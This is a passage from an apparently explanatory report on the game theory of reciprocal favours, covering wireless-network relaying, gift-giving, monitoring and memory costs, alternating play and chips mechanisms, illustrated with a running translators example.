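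In the simulations, each owner had between 10 and 50 sensors placed at random in a 40 by 20 metre area. In every time slot, each sensor sent one reading to a base station, or sink. Receiving a message cost 100 units, and sending it d metres cost d^α. The usual setting was 25 sensors per owner and α = 4. In one version each owner had its own sink, and in the other the owners shared one in the middle of the site.

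Each owner decided whether to ask for the other's help and whether to forward the other's messages. An owner's payoff in each slot was a fixed gain, earned only if all its readings arrived, minus all the energy its sensors used. Because the gain was much larger than the energy used in a slot, an owner wanted its network to keep reporting for as long as possible. A network counted as finished when its first battery ran out.

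An owner's next move could depend only on whether all its latest readings had arrived. Four possible moves after a success and four after a failure gave sixteen possible rules. For each setting, Félegyházi and colleagues generated 100 random layouts, searched all the available strategies for Nash equilibria, and selected the equilibria with the highest payoffs.

Mutual refusal was an equilibrium in every layout. With separate sinks, however, the best equilibrium was much more often for both owners to ask for help and forward each other's messages than for both to refuse. Some of cooperation's advantage may have come from access to the other owner's sink, which could be closer than one's own. With a shared sink, which removes this benefit, cooperation and refusal were about equally common. In both versions, cooperation became less common as the number of sensors rose.

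The path loss exponent (α), which describes how quickly signals weaken with distance, made the biggest difference. With a shared sink and α = 2, none of the 100 layouts had a cooperative equilibrium. As α rose towards 5, cooperative equilibria became much more common and the payoff from refusing fell relative to the payoff from cooperating, so the owners had more to gain from cooperating where signals weakened quickly.

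A single relay halfway along a route shows why. Suppose each owner has one message to send over the same distance d, and each has a sensor halfway along the other's route. The sender saves d^α − (d/2)^α, while the relay spends 100 + (d/2)^α. With the prices from the simulations, the figures are:

| Distance d | α | Sender saves | Relay spends | Smallest w | Smallest w if receiving were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
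| 10 m | 4 | 9,375 | 725 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 10 m | 2 | 75 | 125 | none | 0.33 |
| 3 m | 4 | 76 | 105 | none | 0.07 |

At 10 metres with α = 4, the energy used for receiving hardly matters, because sending the message the whole way would take 10,000 units. With α = 2, sending it that far takes only 100 units, so even a relay that needed no energy to send could not save enough to offset the energy used for receiving. The same is true at 3 metres with α = 4. Relaying starts to save energy overall at about 14 metres when α is 2 and about 3.3 metres when α is 4.

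Short hops also explain why dense networks cooperate less. An owner with many sensors can already pass messages along its own network, so the other owner's sensors can only shorten hops that are already short. If 10 sensors stood on an even grid across the site, neighbours would be 8.9 metres apart. With α = 4, a relay halfway along such a hop would save the sender 12 times the energy the relay used. With 50 sensors, the gap would be 4 metres, and the relay would save only about twice the energy it used. With α = 2, even on the 8.9-metre hop, the relay would save the sender 60 units and use 120. Félegyházi and colleagues give the same explanation, that reception comes to dominate energy use as networks get denser.

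In the simulations, an active sensor receives every message sent to it, including those it then drops. An owner whose sensors drop the other's messages therefore saves the energy of sending them on but still uses energy to receive them until the other owner stops making requests. In the 10-metre example with α = 4, this lowers the smallest w from 0.077 to 0.067. It makes no difference with α = 2, where the sender saves 75 units, less than the 100 an owner must spend on receiving in return.

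The simulations have no continuation probability, because the game ends when the batteries run out. Backward induction would rule out cooperation between owners who could predict the last slot, but none of the sixteen rules depends on the slot number. Félegyházi and colleagues do not report the size of the gain or the battery, so their results do not give a minimum benefit-to-cost ratio.

A simulation like this can show that, under the energy requirements and rules it assumes, helping a competitor's network can be in an owner's interest, and how that interest weakens as reception takes up more of the energy. It cannot show whether real owners would program their sensors to help. The share of layouts with a cooperative equilibrium doesn't predict how often owners would cooperate, because mutual refusal was also an equilibrium in every layout.

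Some of the assumptions may also favour cooperation. No message is lost by accident, so a missing reading always means a refusal. The sensors wake at almost the same time, and the owners never cheat when setting up routes. The lifetime rule is also questionable because, as Fedor and Collier point out, a monitoring network may keep working after some of its sensors have failed.

### Models that count only transmission

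In *A Game Theoretic Study of Energy Efficient Cooperative Wireless Networks*, Brown and Fazel studied two radios that can relay for each other, but counted only transmission energy. Each radio first sends its own message at too low a power to reach its destination reliably without help. Radio 1 then decides whether to relay for radio 2, and after that radio 2 decides whether to relay for radio 1. If a radio gets no help, it sends its message again with the additional energy needed, using as much in total as a direct transmission would have. Every message gets through, so the decisions to relay affect only how much energy each radio uses.

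Let b be the energy that a radio saves when its partner relays, and s the energy it spends relaying in return. The payoffs are then those of the donation game with r = 0, although b and s can differ between the two radios. If each radio stops relaying for good after a refusal, mutual relaying is a Nash equilibrium when

s₁ ≤ b₁ and s₂ ≤ w × b₂,

where the subscripts refer to radios 1 and 2.

Radio 2's condition is the familiar threshold, w ≥ s/b. Radio 1's condition is easier to meet because it decides first. If radio 1 refuses, radio 2 detects this and refuses at once, so radio 1 can never take help without giving any. A surplus is therefore enough for radio 1, however soon the partnership might end.

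Brown and Fazel also considered channels whose quality changes from round to round, so that a relay sometimes takes little energy and sometimes a lot. Radio 2 compares the energy it must spend now with the expected surplus from all later rounds, which is w/(1 − w) times the average surplus per round. If a request would take too much energy, both radios send directly in that round and neither counts it as a refusal. For the translators, if the average surplus is 3 hours and w is 0.9, the later rounds are worth 27 hours. A translator who has just received help would then take on a check of up to 27 hours to keep the partnership going.

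A radio must listen to its partner's message before relaying it, and the model can be extended to include this cost. If listening costs r, and both radios stop listening once cooperation has ended, radio 2's condition becomes s₂ ≤ w × (b₂ − r). Radio 1 would still relay after listening whenever there was a surplus, and neither radio would join without one. For the 10-metre relay with α = 2, the threshold is one third when only transmission is counted. When the 100 units for reception are included, the two radios would not cooperate at any value of w.

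Leaving out the energy used for reception probably matters less in Brown and Fazel's own simulations. They placed the radios on a disk 10 metres in radius with α = 4, where transmission over most distances would use far more energy than reception, based on the energy figures Félegyházi and colleagues used. They set w at 0.98, so radio 2 needed to save only about 2 per cent more energy than it spent. At that w, requiring that no radio gain by refusing barely changed the energy saved when channel quality stayed constant.

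The main loss in these simulations came from how selfish radios divided the savings and chose partners. Each pair used a bargaining rule that maximised the product of their two payoffs, and no two radios could both do better by leaving their partners for each other. With ten or more radios, these partnerships saved about half as much energy as a central controller could have. The controller could save more partly because it could make some radios relay at a loss, which selfish radios would not do.

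In all these examples, the sender can reach its destination without help. *Natural Cooperation in Wireless Networks* (Yang, Klein and Brown, 2009) describes two radios that need help to reach theirs, so the benefit is the whole value of a delivered message instead of the energy saved. The paper sets that value at 1 and the cost of forwarding at c, and finds that cooperation can last when c ≤ w. If c includes both receiving and sending the message, this is the threshold w ≥ (s + r)/b for a helper who bears both costs.

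### Batteries and positions

In *Cooperation in Wireless Ad Hoc Networks*, Srinivasan, Nuggehalli and colleagues modelled a larger group, such as students whose laptops and phones relay messages for one another in classrooms and coffee shops. Each device has a battery that must last until its owner can recharge it. In each time slot, a randomly chosen device has a message to send and asks others to relay it. Those devices accept or refuse before the transmission starts.

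The devices follow a version of generous tit-for-tat. A device refuses a request if it has already relayed its target share, or if the help it has given exceeds the help it has received by more than a small margin. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that if all the others follow this rule, no device can get more of its own requests accepted by following a different one. The devices keep only running totals and do not record how each partner behaved, so the arrangement is closer to generalised than to direct reciprocity.

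This model has no minimum ratio of benefit to cost, because each device tries to get as many requests accepted as its energy budget allows. If N identical devices each have an average budget of ρ per slot, every message needs one relay and each transmission uses 1 unit of energy, the highest acceptance rate they can all have is Nρ/2. The rate is divided by 2 because each device uses as much energy on relaying as on its own messages. With 25 devices and a budget of 0.03, they can accept up to 37.5 per cent of requests.

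Srinivasan and colleagues left out reception on the grounds that transmission uses most of the energy, but this is not true of the radio modules that Fedor and Collier examined. If receiving a message takes a relay r times as much energy as sending one, the best acceptance rate falls to Nρ/(2 + r). When the two take the same energy, the 25 devices can accept only 25 per cent of requests. A device decides before the message arrives, so refusing saves the energy for both receiving and sending, just as the translator who refuses without opening the client's instructions avoids both reading them and doing the work.

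In this model, any device may need any other, because which devices send and which relay is random. Yang and colleagues give an example with fixed positions instead, in which four radios are arranged in a line. The two in the middle need only each other to deliver their messages. The two at the ends need the middle pair but can do nothing for them in return. The middle radios therefore gain nothing by forwarding messages from the ends, however small the cost and however long the network lasts.

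Félegyházi, Hubaux and Buttyán, in *Nash Equilibria of Packet Forwarding Strategies in Wireless Ad Hoc Networks*, studied this problem in networks where every device has its own owner and the routes never change. They concluded that cooperation in such networks needs extra encouragement. In their sensor simulations, owners cooperated without it in many layouts, probably because each owner had sensors all over the site, so both sides usually had something to offer. The owner of a single badly placed device may have nothing to offer in return.

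## What do finding, watching and remembering a partner add to the cost?

Even partners who each have something to offer face costs beyond those of the favours themselves. They have to find each other, learn to work together, make sure the help they get is genuine, and keep track of what the other has done. The threshold also depends on how well a party could do without its partner, because losing a partner is a weak punishment for someone who can easily manage alone.

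### Somewhere else to go

The threshold w ≥ s/v assumes that a translator gets nothing once the partner has stopped helping. Suppose that the translator could then turn to a proofreading service, worth a net o hours per round, which is no use to anyone who already has a partner. Helping for ever is still worth (v − s)/(1 − w). Refusing brings v now and o in every later round, or v + wo/(1 − w) in total. Helping is at least as good when

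w ≥ s/(v − o).

If the service is worth 1 hour, the smallest w rises from 0.57 to 4/6, or 0.67, and the partnership has to last three rounds on average. If it is worth 2 hours, w must be at least 0.80. At 3 hours the service is worth as much as the exchange, so no partnership is long enough. The smallest benefit required is r + o + s/w, so an hour gained outside the partnership raises it by an hour, as an hour of reading does.

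The same inequality limits how much partners will do for each other. With w at 0.9 and no outside option, two translators could keep exchanging checks that took up to 6.3 hours each. An outside option worth 1 hour lowers the limit to 5.4 hours, and one worth 2 hours lowers it to 4.5.

Kranton (1996), in *Reciprocal Exchange*, modeled a market as the outside option to reciprocal exchange. Each person makes one kind of good and wants different goods at different times. In the market, buyers with money search for sellers, and the search is quicker when more people take part, so the market's value depends on how many others use it. Reciprocal partners don't have to search, but each can get only what the other makes. The cost of making a good varies from one occasion to the next, and partners agree to supply each other whenever that cost is below some limit. If either breaks the agreement, both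 trade only in the market from then on.

A partner is most tempted to refuse a favour when it is costly and they want nothing in return that day. They will still do it if the future value of the relationship, minus the cost of the favour, is at least what they could expect from the market. A larger market therefore lowers the maximum cost that partners will bear for each other, and beyond a critical size it can end reciprocal exchange. Reciprocity is easier to sustain when people value the future highly. It is also easier when goods are close substitutes, because a partner can then more often supply what is wanted.

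Kranton then let each new generation choose whichever kind of exchange had yielded more in the previous period. A market that starts above its critical size grows until everyone uses it, while one that starts below shrinks until everyone has a reciprocal partner. A large market can therefore destroy reciprocal exchange that would have served everyone better, and widespread reciprocity can keep a better market from developing.

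Kranton uses the model to interpret two ethnographic accounts. The !Kung of the Kalahari once shared meat and exchanged gifts in villages where the huts faced inwards and everyone could see what the others ate. After the government of Botswana encouraged trade with them, they began to hoard goods, turned their huts away from the centre and moved their hearths indoors. In Cairo, people get jobs and subsidised goods through personal connections, which leaves less for people without connections and makes connections more valuable. Both accounts fit the model, but neither is a test of it. The !Kung also took up farming and gained access to new goods, so the weaker punishment for refusing to share was at most one of several causes.

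### Paying to begin

In Kranton's model, someone who leaves a partner can't find another. If they could find one immediately, and the new partner knew nothing of their past, losing a partner would be no punishment. Whatever the value of w, a translator would do better to take a check from a different colleague every round and give none, gaining 7 hours each time, than to stay loyal and gain 3.

A cost of starting each partnership can. Suppose two translators must each spend F hours learning the other's terminology and habits before either can check the other's work, and this knowledge is useless with anyone else. A translator who refuses and moves on saves s now, but has to spend F again if there is another round. Refusing doesn't pay when

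F ≥ s/w.

The starting cost must not be so high that nobody would begin. A loyal translator expects a total surplus of (v − s)/(1 − w), so joining is worthwhile when

F ≤ (v − s)/(1 − w).

At w = 0.9, any starting cost between 4.4 and 30 hours satisfies both conditions. At w = 0.5, no starting cost satisfies both, because deterring cheating takes at least 8 hours and more than 6 is not worth spending. A suitable F exists when s/w is at most (v − s)/(1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ s/v, the same threshold as for partners who can never replace each other. Both limits still apply if partnerships sometimes break up by chance and the translators have to spend F again, as long as w is the chance that the present partnership continues.

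The threshold stays at 0.57, but the partners lose part of what they would have gained. At w = 0.9, the smallest sufficient F takes 4.4 of the 30 hours of expected surplus. At w = 0.6, it takes 6.7 of the 7.5 hours, and at the threshold it takes the whole surplus.

Time spent looking for a new partner can also deter cheating, because the surplus a translator loses between partners acts as the starting cost. At w = 0.9, a translator loses 3 hours by going one round without a partner, which is too little to deter cheating, and 5.7 hours by going two rounds, which is enough. Making partners easier to find can therefore make them less reliable.

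Carmichael and Macleod (1997), in *Gift giving and the evolution of cooperation*, proposed that the custom of giving gifts at the start of a relationship works in this way. When two people exchange gifts of the same kind, each pays for one and receives one, so the cost to each is the difference between the gift's price and its value to the recipient. If the gift were worth its full price to the recipient, the exchange would cost neither person anything and would not deter anyone. Carmichael and Macleod therefore expect gifts to have little practical use, though they conclude that the custom itself is useful.

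Corbett's *Gift Giving Between Computational Agents in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2008) restates their limits on the size of the gift, which in the donation game are the two limits on F above. Corbett simulated 100 players over 30 generations. Players each received 10 when both helped and 1 when both refused, and a player who refused a helpful partner received 19. Each pair had a 75 per cent chance of surviving each round. With these values, the gift should cost between 12 and 36.

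Without gifts, every player refused. With a gift of 13, cooperators took over most of the population even when they began as one player in ten, and their average payoff was 23.78, compared with 3.77 without gifts. But when cheats could pass on the gifts they had received, they had to buy only one and became the majority. This may help explain why people court each other with flowers and dinners, which the recipient can't give to someone else later. Cheats also took over when the gifts cost about 100.

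In one of Corbett's results, cooperators who exchanged a gift of 10 with each other did better than those who insisted on 13, although 10 is below the theoretical minimum. This probably worked because most players looking for a partner were cheats, who gained little from meeting one another, whereas the minimum is calculated as if a cheat always finds a cooperator. The result points to a weakness in the custom, because each pair would prefer a smaller opening gift, but if every pair used one, cheating would become worthwhile again.

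In Lie-Panis and Hilbe's *Cooperation investments*, a player can also prepare before meeting anyone, by incurring a one-time cost k that reduces the cost of every later favour. The player then deals with a series of partners, each of whom uses the player's reputation to decide whether to trust them. Some players are patient and others care mostly about the present.

In the main numerical example, a partner's trust is worth 1 to the player, and returning the favour costs 0.9, or 0.5 after the investment, which itself costs k. A patient player, with a discount factor of 0.75, would accept a cost of up to 0.75 to keep the next partner's trust, so returning favours is worthwhile only after investing. If partners can't see the investment, it is worthwhile for the patient player when k is at most 0.75. If partners can see it and trust only those who have invested, a patient player will invest when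 k is at most 1.5, while an impatient player, who means to cheat the first partner, will invest only when k is at most 0.25. For any k between 0.25 and 1.5, therefore, only the patient player invests, and a partner who sees the investment can be sure of getting the favour back.

The difference can be large for the translators too. At w = 0.5, they can't keep up an exchange in which each check takes 4 hours, but they could if training cut that to 3. If the partner couldn't see the training, a translator would spend at most 1 hour on it, because a translator who skipped it could still take a check and give nothing back. If the partner refused to help anyone untrained, the training would be worth up to 8 hours.

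General training is useful with any partner, unlike knowledge of one partner's terminology, so it doesn't stop a cheat from moving on. In Lie-Panis and Hilbe's model, the player's reputation does that. In their simulations, cooperation arose in the range the theory predicted but disappeared before the investment reached its theoretical maximum.

### Watching

A translator can see at once whether a check has arrived, but not whether the checker read the text carefully. Suppose finding out takes m hours of rereading, and the partnership ends if either translator discovers a careless check. If both reread everything, a translator who plans to be careless can also skip the rereading, so the threshold is (s + m)/v. The threshold rises to 0.71 when rereading takes 1 hour and reaches 1 when it takes 3.

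Rereading only now and then is cheaper. After each round, the translators could roll dice to decide whether both will reread, with probability μ. A careless translator gains v per round until caught, so care is at least as good when

(v − s − μm)/(1 − w) ≥ v/(1 − w + wμ).

More frequent rereading catches a careless partner sooner but uses up more of the surplus. The table gives the frequency that allows the shortest partnership.

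| Hours to reread (m) | Best chance of rereading (μ) | Smallest w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.96 |

Cooperation is possible even when a reread takes more than three times the surplus of a round, if the partnership is long enough. But these figures depend on the translators actually rereading whenever the dice roll requires it. A translator who is certain that the partner was careful learns nothing from rereading and would do better to skip it, and a partner who knows this can be careless.

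Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2008) studied this problem for repeated games in general in *The folk theorem for repeated games with observation costs*. Players can't see whether others are watching, so they can't directly punish a failure to watch. Grim trigger doesn't work because it gives players no reason to bear the cost of watching a partner who is sure to cooperate. Miyagawa and colleagues nevertheless proved that cooperation is possible however much watching costs, if the players are patient enough.

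In the working paper by Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004), players mostly cooperate, but each deliberately defects with a small probability, so the others have something to learn by watching. A public random draw, such as the last digits of a stock index, determines when everyone should watch. Players seen defecting face a chance of punishment just large enough to cancel their gain.

Another draw may then select one player to be examined. That player has to show, through their choice of action, whether a particular player cooperated in the previous round, and has to guess if they didn't watch. Another player, who in a pair must be the partner, gets a free but unreliable signal of the answer and chooses an action to approve or disapprove. Approval makes the next stretch of cooperation slightly better for the examined player, and disapproval makes it slightly worse. Because that stretch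 is long, even a slight difference is enough to make watching worthwhile.

Because watching is rare, its average cost per round can be very small, and players can get almost the whole surplus if they are patient enough. A higher cost of watching requires more patience. The theorem gives no formula for the smallest w, and the strategies are so elaborate that it is hard to imagine two translators using them. The theorem also assumes that every player's actions at least slightly affect what someone else sees for free.

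### Remembering

Reciprocity takes memory, since a player who helps conditionally has to remember what the partner did. Game theorists often represent a strategy as a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each state specifies whether to help or refuse, and the partner's action determines which state comes next. The number of states measures how complicated the strategy is. Always defect needs one state, while grim trigger needs two, a helping state and a refusing state that the machine never leaves.

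When two grim-trigger machines play each other, both help for ever and neither enters its refusing state. If each state costs even a little to maintain, a player can save that cost and still receive the same help by switching to a machine that always helps. But that machine can't punish, so the partner then does best by switching to one that always defects. Tit-for-tat has the same problem, because each player must maintain a refusing state to deter the other, even though neither uses it while both help.

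Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave this argument its strictest form. Players care first about their average payoff and prefer a machine with fewer states only to break ties, and each machine must remain the best choice at every stage of the game. Under these conditions, cooperation can't be the outcome. Abreu and Rubinstein (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, required only that each machine be the best choice at the start. They found "a striking discontinuity" in which the possible payoffs become much more restricted as soon as players care at all about the number of states.

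Some cooperation survives in Abreu and Rubinstein's version. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (Muhammad and Joseph, 2026) works out how much each state of a player's machine can cost before mutual help becomes impossible. In its model, a player's payoff is the long-run average per round minus a cost λ for each state.

### A password that doubles as a punishment

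Their solution puts the punishment at the beginning, where the players have to use it. A "password" machine has N refusing states in a row, followed by one helping state. It moves one state along each time the partner also refuses, and after N mutual refusals it helps for as long as the partner does. If the partner helps too early or refuses later, the machine goes back to the first state. Two of these machines refuse each other N times and then help each other for ever.

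A player can't drop the refusing states, because it needs them to get through the password. The partner's machine refuses N times in a row. Those rounds all look the same to the player, so it has to count them to know when to start helping. That takes N + 1 states, and a smaller machine never reaches lasting mutual help.

One remaining temptation is to wait for the partner to start helping, refuse, go through the password again, and repeat this forever. With a password of N refusals, the player gets T once every N + 1 rounds and P in the others. For the translators, with T = 7, R = 3 and P = 0, this averages 3.5 hours per round when N = 1, more than the 3 hours from helping, but only 2.33 when N = 2. Their password therefore needs at least two refusals.

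The other temptation is to earn the same average with the cheapest possible machine, always defect. It refuses in every round, so it gets through the password by accident, exploits the partner once and starts again. The password machine is at least as good when

R − λ(N + 1) ≥ (NP + T)/(N + 1) − λ.

Solving for the state cost gives the largest λ that a password of length N can bear:

g(N) = [N(R − P) − (T − R)] / [N(N + 1)].

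With the translators' payoffs, mutual help survives as long as each state costs no more than (3N − 4)/(N(N + 1)) hours per round. This limit is 0.33 for N = 2, 0.42 for N = 3, 0.40 for N = 4 and 0.37 for N = 5. It peaks at N = 3 because a longer password makes exploitation less frequent but requires more states. The limit there is 5/12 of an hour, or 25 minutes. At that limit, the four states cost 1.67 hours a round, leaving 1.33 of the 3-hour surplus. Always defect gets 7 hours every fourth round, an average of 1.75, and has 1.33 left after the cost of its one state.

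Muhammad and Joseph proved that no other pair of machines can do better. In any equilibrium that leads to lasting mutual help, a machine with n states must help a permanent refuser at least once every n rounds. If it didn't, it would get stuck refusing, and the extra states would never have led to mutual help. Always defect can therefore earn at least T/n on average when P = 0, which gives the same limit as the password.

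In the donation game, the formula can also be turned round to give the smallest surplus that will support mutual help at a given state cost:

v − s ≥ λ(N + 1) + s/N,

using whichever N makes the right-hand side smallest. With s = 4 and r = 3, this gives:

| Cost per state per round (λ) | Best N | Smallest surplus | Smallest benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 hours | 20 | 0.41 | 7.41 |
| 0.1 hours | 6 | 1.37 | 8.37 |
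| 5/12 hours | 3 | 3.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 hour | 2 | 5.00 | 12.00 |

When states are free and the partnership never ends, any surplus is enough. Once each state has a cost, λ, the required surplus rises steeply at first, roughly in proportion to the square root of λ. A state that costs 36 seconds a round requires a surplus of about 25 minutes.

### Changing machines halfway

The password solution depends on each player choosing a machine once and keeping it. After the opening refusals, both machines stay in the helping state. A player who could change machines at that point would switch to one that always helps, which behaves the same way but costs λ instead of λ(N + 1). The partner could then refuse without being punished. Semi-perfect equilibrium, the stricter standard Rubinstein used, requires that no player would gain by changing machines at any point during play. Muhammad and Joseph show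 that no pair of machines that ends in mutual help can meet this standard, however small the state cost.

Taking turns can meet it. Muhammad and Joseph describe a two-state "alternator" that helps in one round and refuses in the next, while its partner does the opposite. If the partner refuses when it should have helped, the alternator keeps refusing until the partner helps. Both states stay in use, so there is nothing to discard. In the donation game, this arrangement survives if λ is at most half the sending cost or half the surplus, whichever is smaller. For the translators the limit is 1.5 hours, more than three times the limit for mutual help. At any higher state cost, mutual refusal is the only semi-perfect equilibrium. But taking turns halves the average surplus before state costs.

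Under the weaker Nash standard, some help is still possible at a state cost of 1.5 hours, and none is possible above 3. The outcome between those costs is an open question. Muhammad and Joseph conjecture that either the password or the alternator always sets the limit. They checked this by computer for small machines, but only with payoffs where P is no higher than the average of R and S. The translators' payoffs don't meet this condition, because P is 0 and that average is −0.5.

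All these results depend on what counts as complexity. As Muhammad and Joseph recount, Banks and Sundaram showed in 1990 that if the links between a machine's states count as well, players refuse in every round. Limits on memory can also help cooperation. In 1985, Neyman showed that two players with sufficiently simple machines can cooperate even when the number of rounds is fixed, since a machine with too few states can't count to the last round.

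Muhammad and Joseph's model has no discounting, so its results can't be expressed as a smallest w. The opening refusals don't lower the average payoff over an endless game, but they would reduce the expected surplus in a partnership that might end. At w = 0.9, three opening rounds without help would reduce each translator's expected surplus of 30 hours by 8.1 hours, before subtracting the cost of any states.

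## What if favours are repaid late, rarely or unequally?

So far, both translators have needed a check in every round, and each has received as much help as they gave. Favours are rarely this regular. A colleague who gets help in March may have no chance to return it until August, and the return favour may be worth more or less than the original.

### Waiting for repayment

Suppose one translator checks a text now, the partner returns the favour n periods later, and they go on taking turns with the same gap between favours. With a discount factor of δ, a payoff one period away counts for δ times as much as the same payoff today. The translator whose turn it is spends s now and receives v after n periods, and the same two payoffs recur every 2n periods. Always helping is therefore worth

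(δⁿv − s)/(1 − δ²ⁿ).

A refusal ends the exchange, after which neither side gains or loses anything, so helping is worthwhile when

δⁿ ≥ s/v.

For the translators, s/v is 0.57. With δ at 0.9, a payoff five periods away counts for 0.59 of its full value and a payoff six periods away for 0.53, so they can tolerate a delay of five periods but not six.

If a favour is repaid after n periods, the smallest sufficient benefit is r + s/δⁿ. It rises from 7.4 hours for a delay of one period to 9.8 for five, 14.5 for ten and 35.9 for twenty. Delay, like a low w, increases only the sending-cost term. At δ = 0.5, even a one-period delay is too long for the translators. Experimenters have asked whether blue jays discount the future too steeply to cooperate.

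### Taking turns

When repayment comes later, the two parties no longer choose at the same moment. Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of alternating prisoner's dilemma with memory N*, give donors and recipients as an example that the usual simultaneous game can fit badly. Turn-taking does not by itself raise the threshold, since the condition above is still δ ≥ s/v with one period between turns. *Is the repeated prisoner's dilemma a good model of reciprocal altruism* (1988) likewise found that a version with sequential moves kept the essential properties of the standard model.

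Turn-taking does change which strategies do well. *The alternating prisoner's dilemma* (Sigmund and Nowak, 1994) compared a game in which players move simultaneously with one in which they take turns. A frequent winner of the simultaneous game was win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. In the alternating game, evolution tended towards generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a refusal.

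After an accidental refusal in the simultaneous game, two win-stay, lose-shift players both refuse in the next round and then both go back to helping. When they take turns, each helps if the last two moves were the same and refuses if they differed. From the accident on, the moves repeat in the order refuse, refuse, help until somebody makes another mistake. Two tit-for-tat players taking turns do even worse after the same accident, because each copies the other's refusal and all help stops.

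A strategy called firm-but-fair refuses only after it has helped and the partner has refused, so it recovers quickly from a slip. If one player slips and refuses, the other refuses once, the first then helps, and both carry on helping. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* is about this strategy under another name. Its weakness is that it offers help again after both sides have refused, so a permanent refuser gets help on every second turn. In the translators' case, the refuser would gain an average of 3.5 hours a round, more than the 3 hours from mutual help. Firm-but-fair can withstand this only if v is at least twice s, and for the translators v is only 1.75 times s.

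Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, worked out exactly which strategies can sustain full cooperation when each depends only on the two players' last moves. They showed that it is enough to test a strategy against four rivals: always help, always refuse, tit-for-tat, and the reverse of tit-for-tat. Let q₁ be the chance that a player helps after helping and meeting a refusal, q₂ the chance after both refused, and q₃ the chance after refusing a partner who helped. A strategy that always helps after mutual help is an equilibrium in an endless game without mistakes when

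q₁ ≤ 1 − q₂ × s/(v − s) and q₁ ≤ 1 − q₃ × s/v.

Their version has no receiving cost, so it uses b where this report uses v. The same conditions apply in the simultaneous game. After mutual refusal, a translator who never tolerates exploitation (q₁ = 0) can offer help again with a probability of up to 0.75. Firm-but-fair is too generous because it offers help every time.

Park and colleagues found that when players can make mistakes, fewer strategies remain: players must always return help and, after both refuse, must offer it again with one particular probability. For the strategy closest to firm-but-fair, that probability approaches 1 − s/v as mistakes become rare, a limit of 0.43 for the translators. Early simulations, including Marcus Frean's in 1994, had often ended near such strategies, but without an explanation.

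In simulations of evolving populations, Park and colleagues found almost no difference between the two games when nobody made mistakes. When 2 per cent of moves went wrong, players who took turns cooperated less than those who moved at the same time, especially at intermediate ratios of benefit to cost. Players who took turns were more likely to cooperate when they alternated strictly than when chance decided who moved next.

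These models assume that a favour is worth the same whatever happened before. In *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, Sun, Su and Wang (2025) let its value depend on recent behaviour, as when herders who overgraze a pasture find less grass on it the next season. In their main case, a refusal saves the cost of helping but makes the partner's next favour less valuable, even if the partner keeps helping. If that loss exceeds the cost of helping, a player never gains by refusing, and any strategy that helps after mutual help is an equilibrium. They nevertheless found that taking turns generally reduced cooperation in changing environments. A player who refuses can sometimes leave the partner to bear more of the damage.

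### When help is rarely needed

Needs may also arise at random. Suppose that in each period each translator has a text to check with probability p, and that the two never need help at once. A translator who agrees to help spends s now. From the next period on, the partnership brings an expected surplus of p(v − s) per period, and a refusal would forfeit all of it. Helping is worthwhile when

s ≤ δp(v − s)/(1 − δ), or v/s ≥ 1 + (1 − δ)/(δp).

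With δ = 0.95, the net value of a favour must be at least 1.53 times its sending cost if p is 0.1, and 6.26 times if p is 0.01. The translators' ratio of 1.75 is enough if each translator needs help at least once every 14 periods on average.

The table compares this with an exchange in which the helper's turn to receive help comes after a fixed wait, equal to the average wait here.

| Chance of needing help (p) | Average wait | Smallest v/s, random need | Smallest v/s, fixed wait |
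|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 periods | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.1 | 10 periods | 1.53 | 1.67 |
| 0.05 | 20 periods | 2.05 | 2.79 |
| 0.01 | 100 periods | 6.26 | 169 |

Reciprocal help is much easier to sustain when need is random than when repayment comes after a long fixed delay. Someone who needs help once in a hundred periods on average might still need it soon, and that possibility accounts for most of the value of keeping a partner. A repayment 100 periods away counts for almost nothing, so delaying it to 200 makes little difference.

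Prendergast and Stole (2000), in *Barter Relationships*, reached the continuous-time form of this rule while studying Russian firms and individuals who traded without cash in the 1990s. If each party needs something λ times a year on average and discounts the future at a rate i per year, the condition becomes v/s ≥ 1 + i/λ. The threshold depends on how often needs arise compared with how fast the future loses value. For two neighbours who each need one favour a year, the ratio must be at least 1.2 if i is 20 per cent.

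In their model, partners can also choose how large a favour to do. A favour of size q is worth q to the receiver and costs the giver q²/2, so the benefit-to-cost ratio is 2/q, which is higher for smaller favours. The best size is 1, which partners can sustain if λ/i is at least 1. When needs are rarer than that, partners can still exchange smaller favours, up to 0.67 at λ/i = 0.5 and 0.40 at λ/i = 0.25.

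### Keeping a balance

The rare-need threshold assumes that each party can tell when the other could have helped but didn't. Often, only the helper knows whether they had time. A translator who says "not this month" may be busy or shirking, and a partnership that ended at the first missed favour would not last long.

In 2001 the economist Markus Möbius proposed a solution that *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell, 2013) describes as a "chips mechanism". Each player starts with some chips. Whoever does a favour receives a chip from the other, and a player who has run out gets no more favours until they do one. Neither player has to judge whether an excuse is true, because a player who falsely claims to be too busy earns no chip.

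The simplest arrangement uses a single chip, so whoever did the last favour waits for one in return before doing another. Kalla (2010), in *Favor-trading with Concave Utility Functions*, calculated the discount factor δ this requires when two people privately receive windfalls at random and the one in debt shares a windfall equally. In one example, where each person has a 30 per cent chance of a windfall per period, δ must be at least 0.78. In terms of v and s, the condition is v/s ≥ 1 + (1 − δ)/(δp), where p is now the chance of being able to do a favour. This threshold is the same as for needs that everyone can see, but privacy halves the number of favours because the creditor does none while waiting.

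More chips allow more favours, at the price of a higher threshold. The following figures apply the same algebra with δ = 0.95.

| Chips in all | Share of possible favours done | Smallest v/s, p = 0.1 | Smallest v/s, p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.53 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 2.86 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 11.5 | 3.25 |

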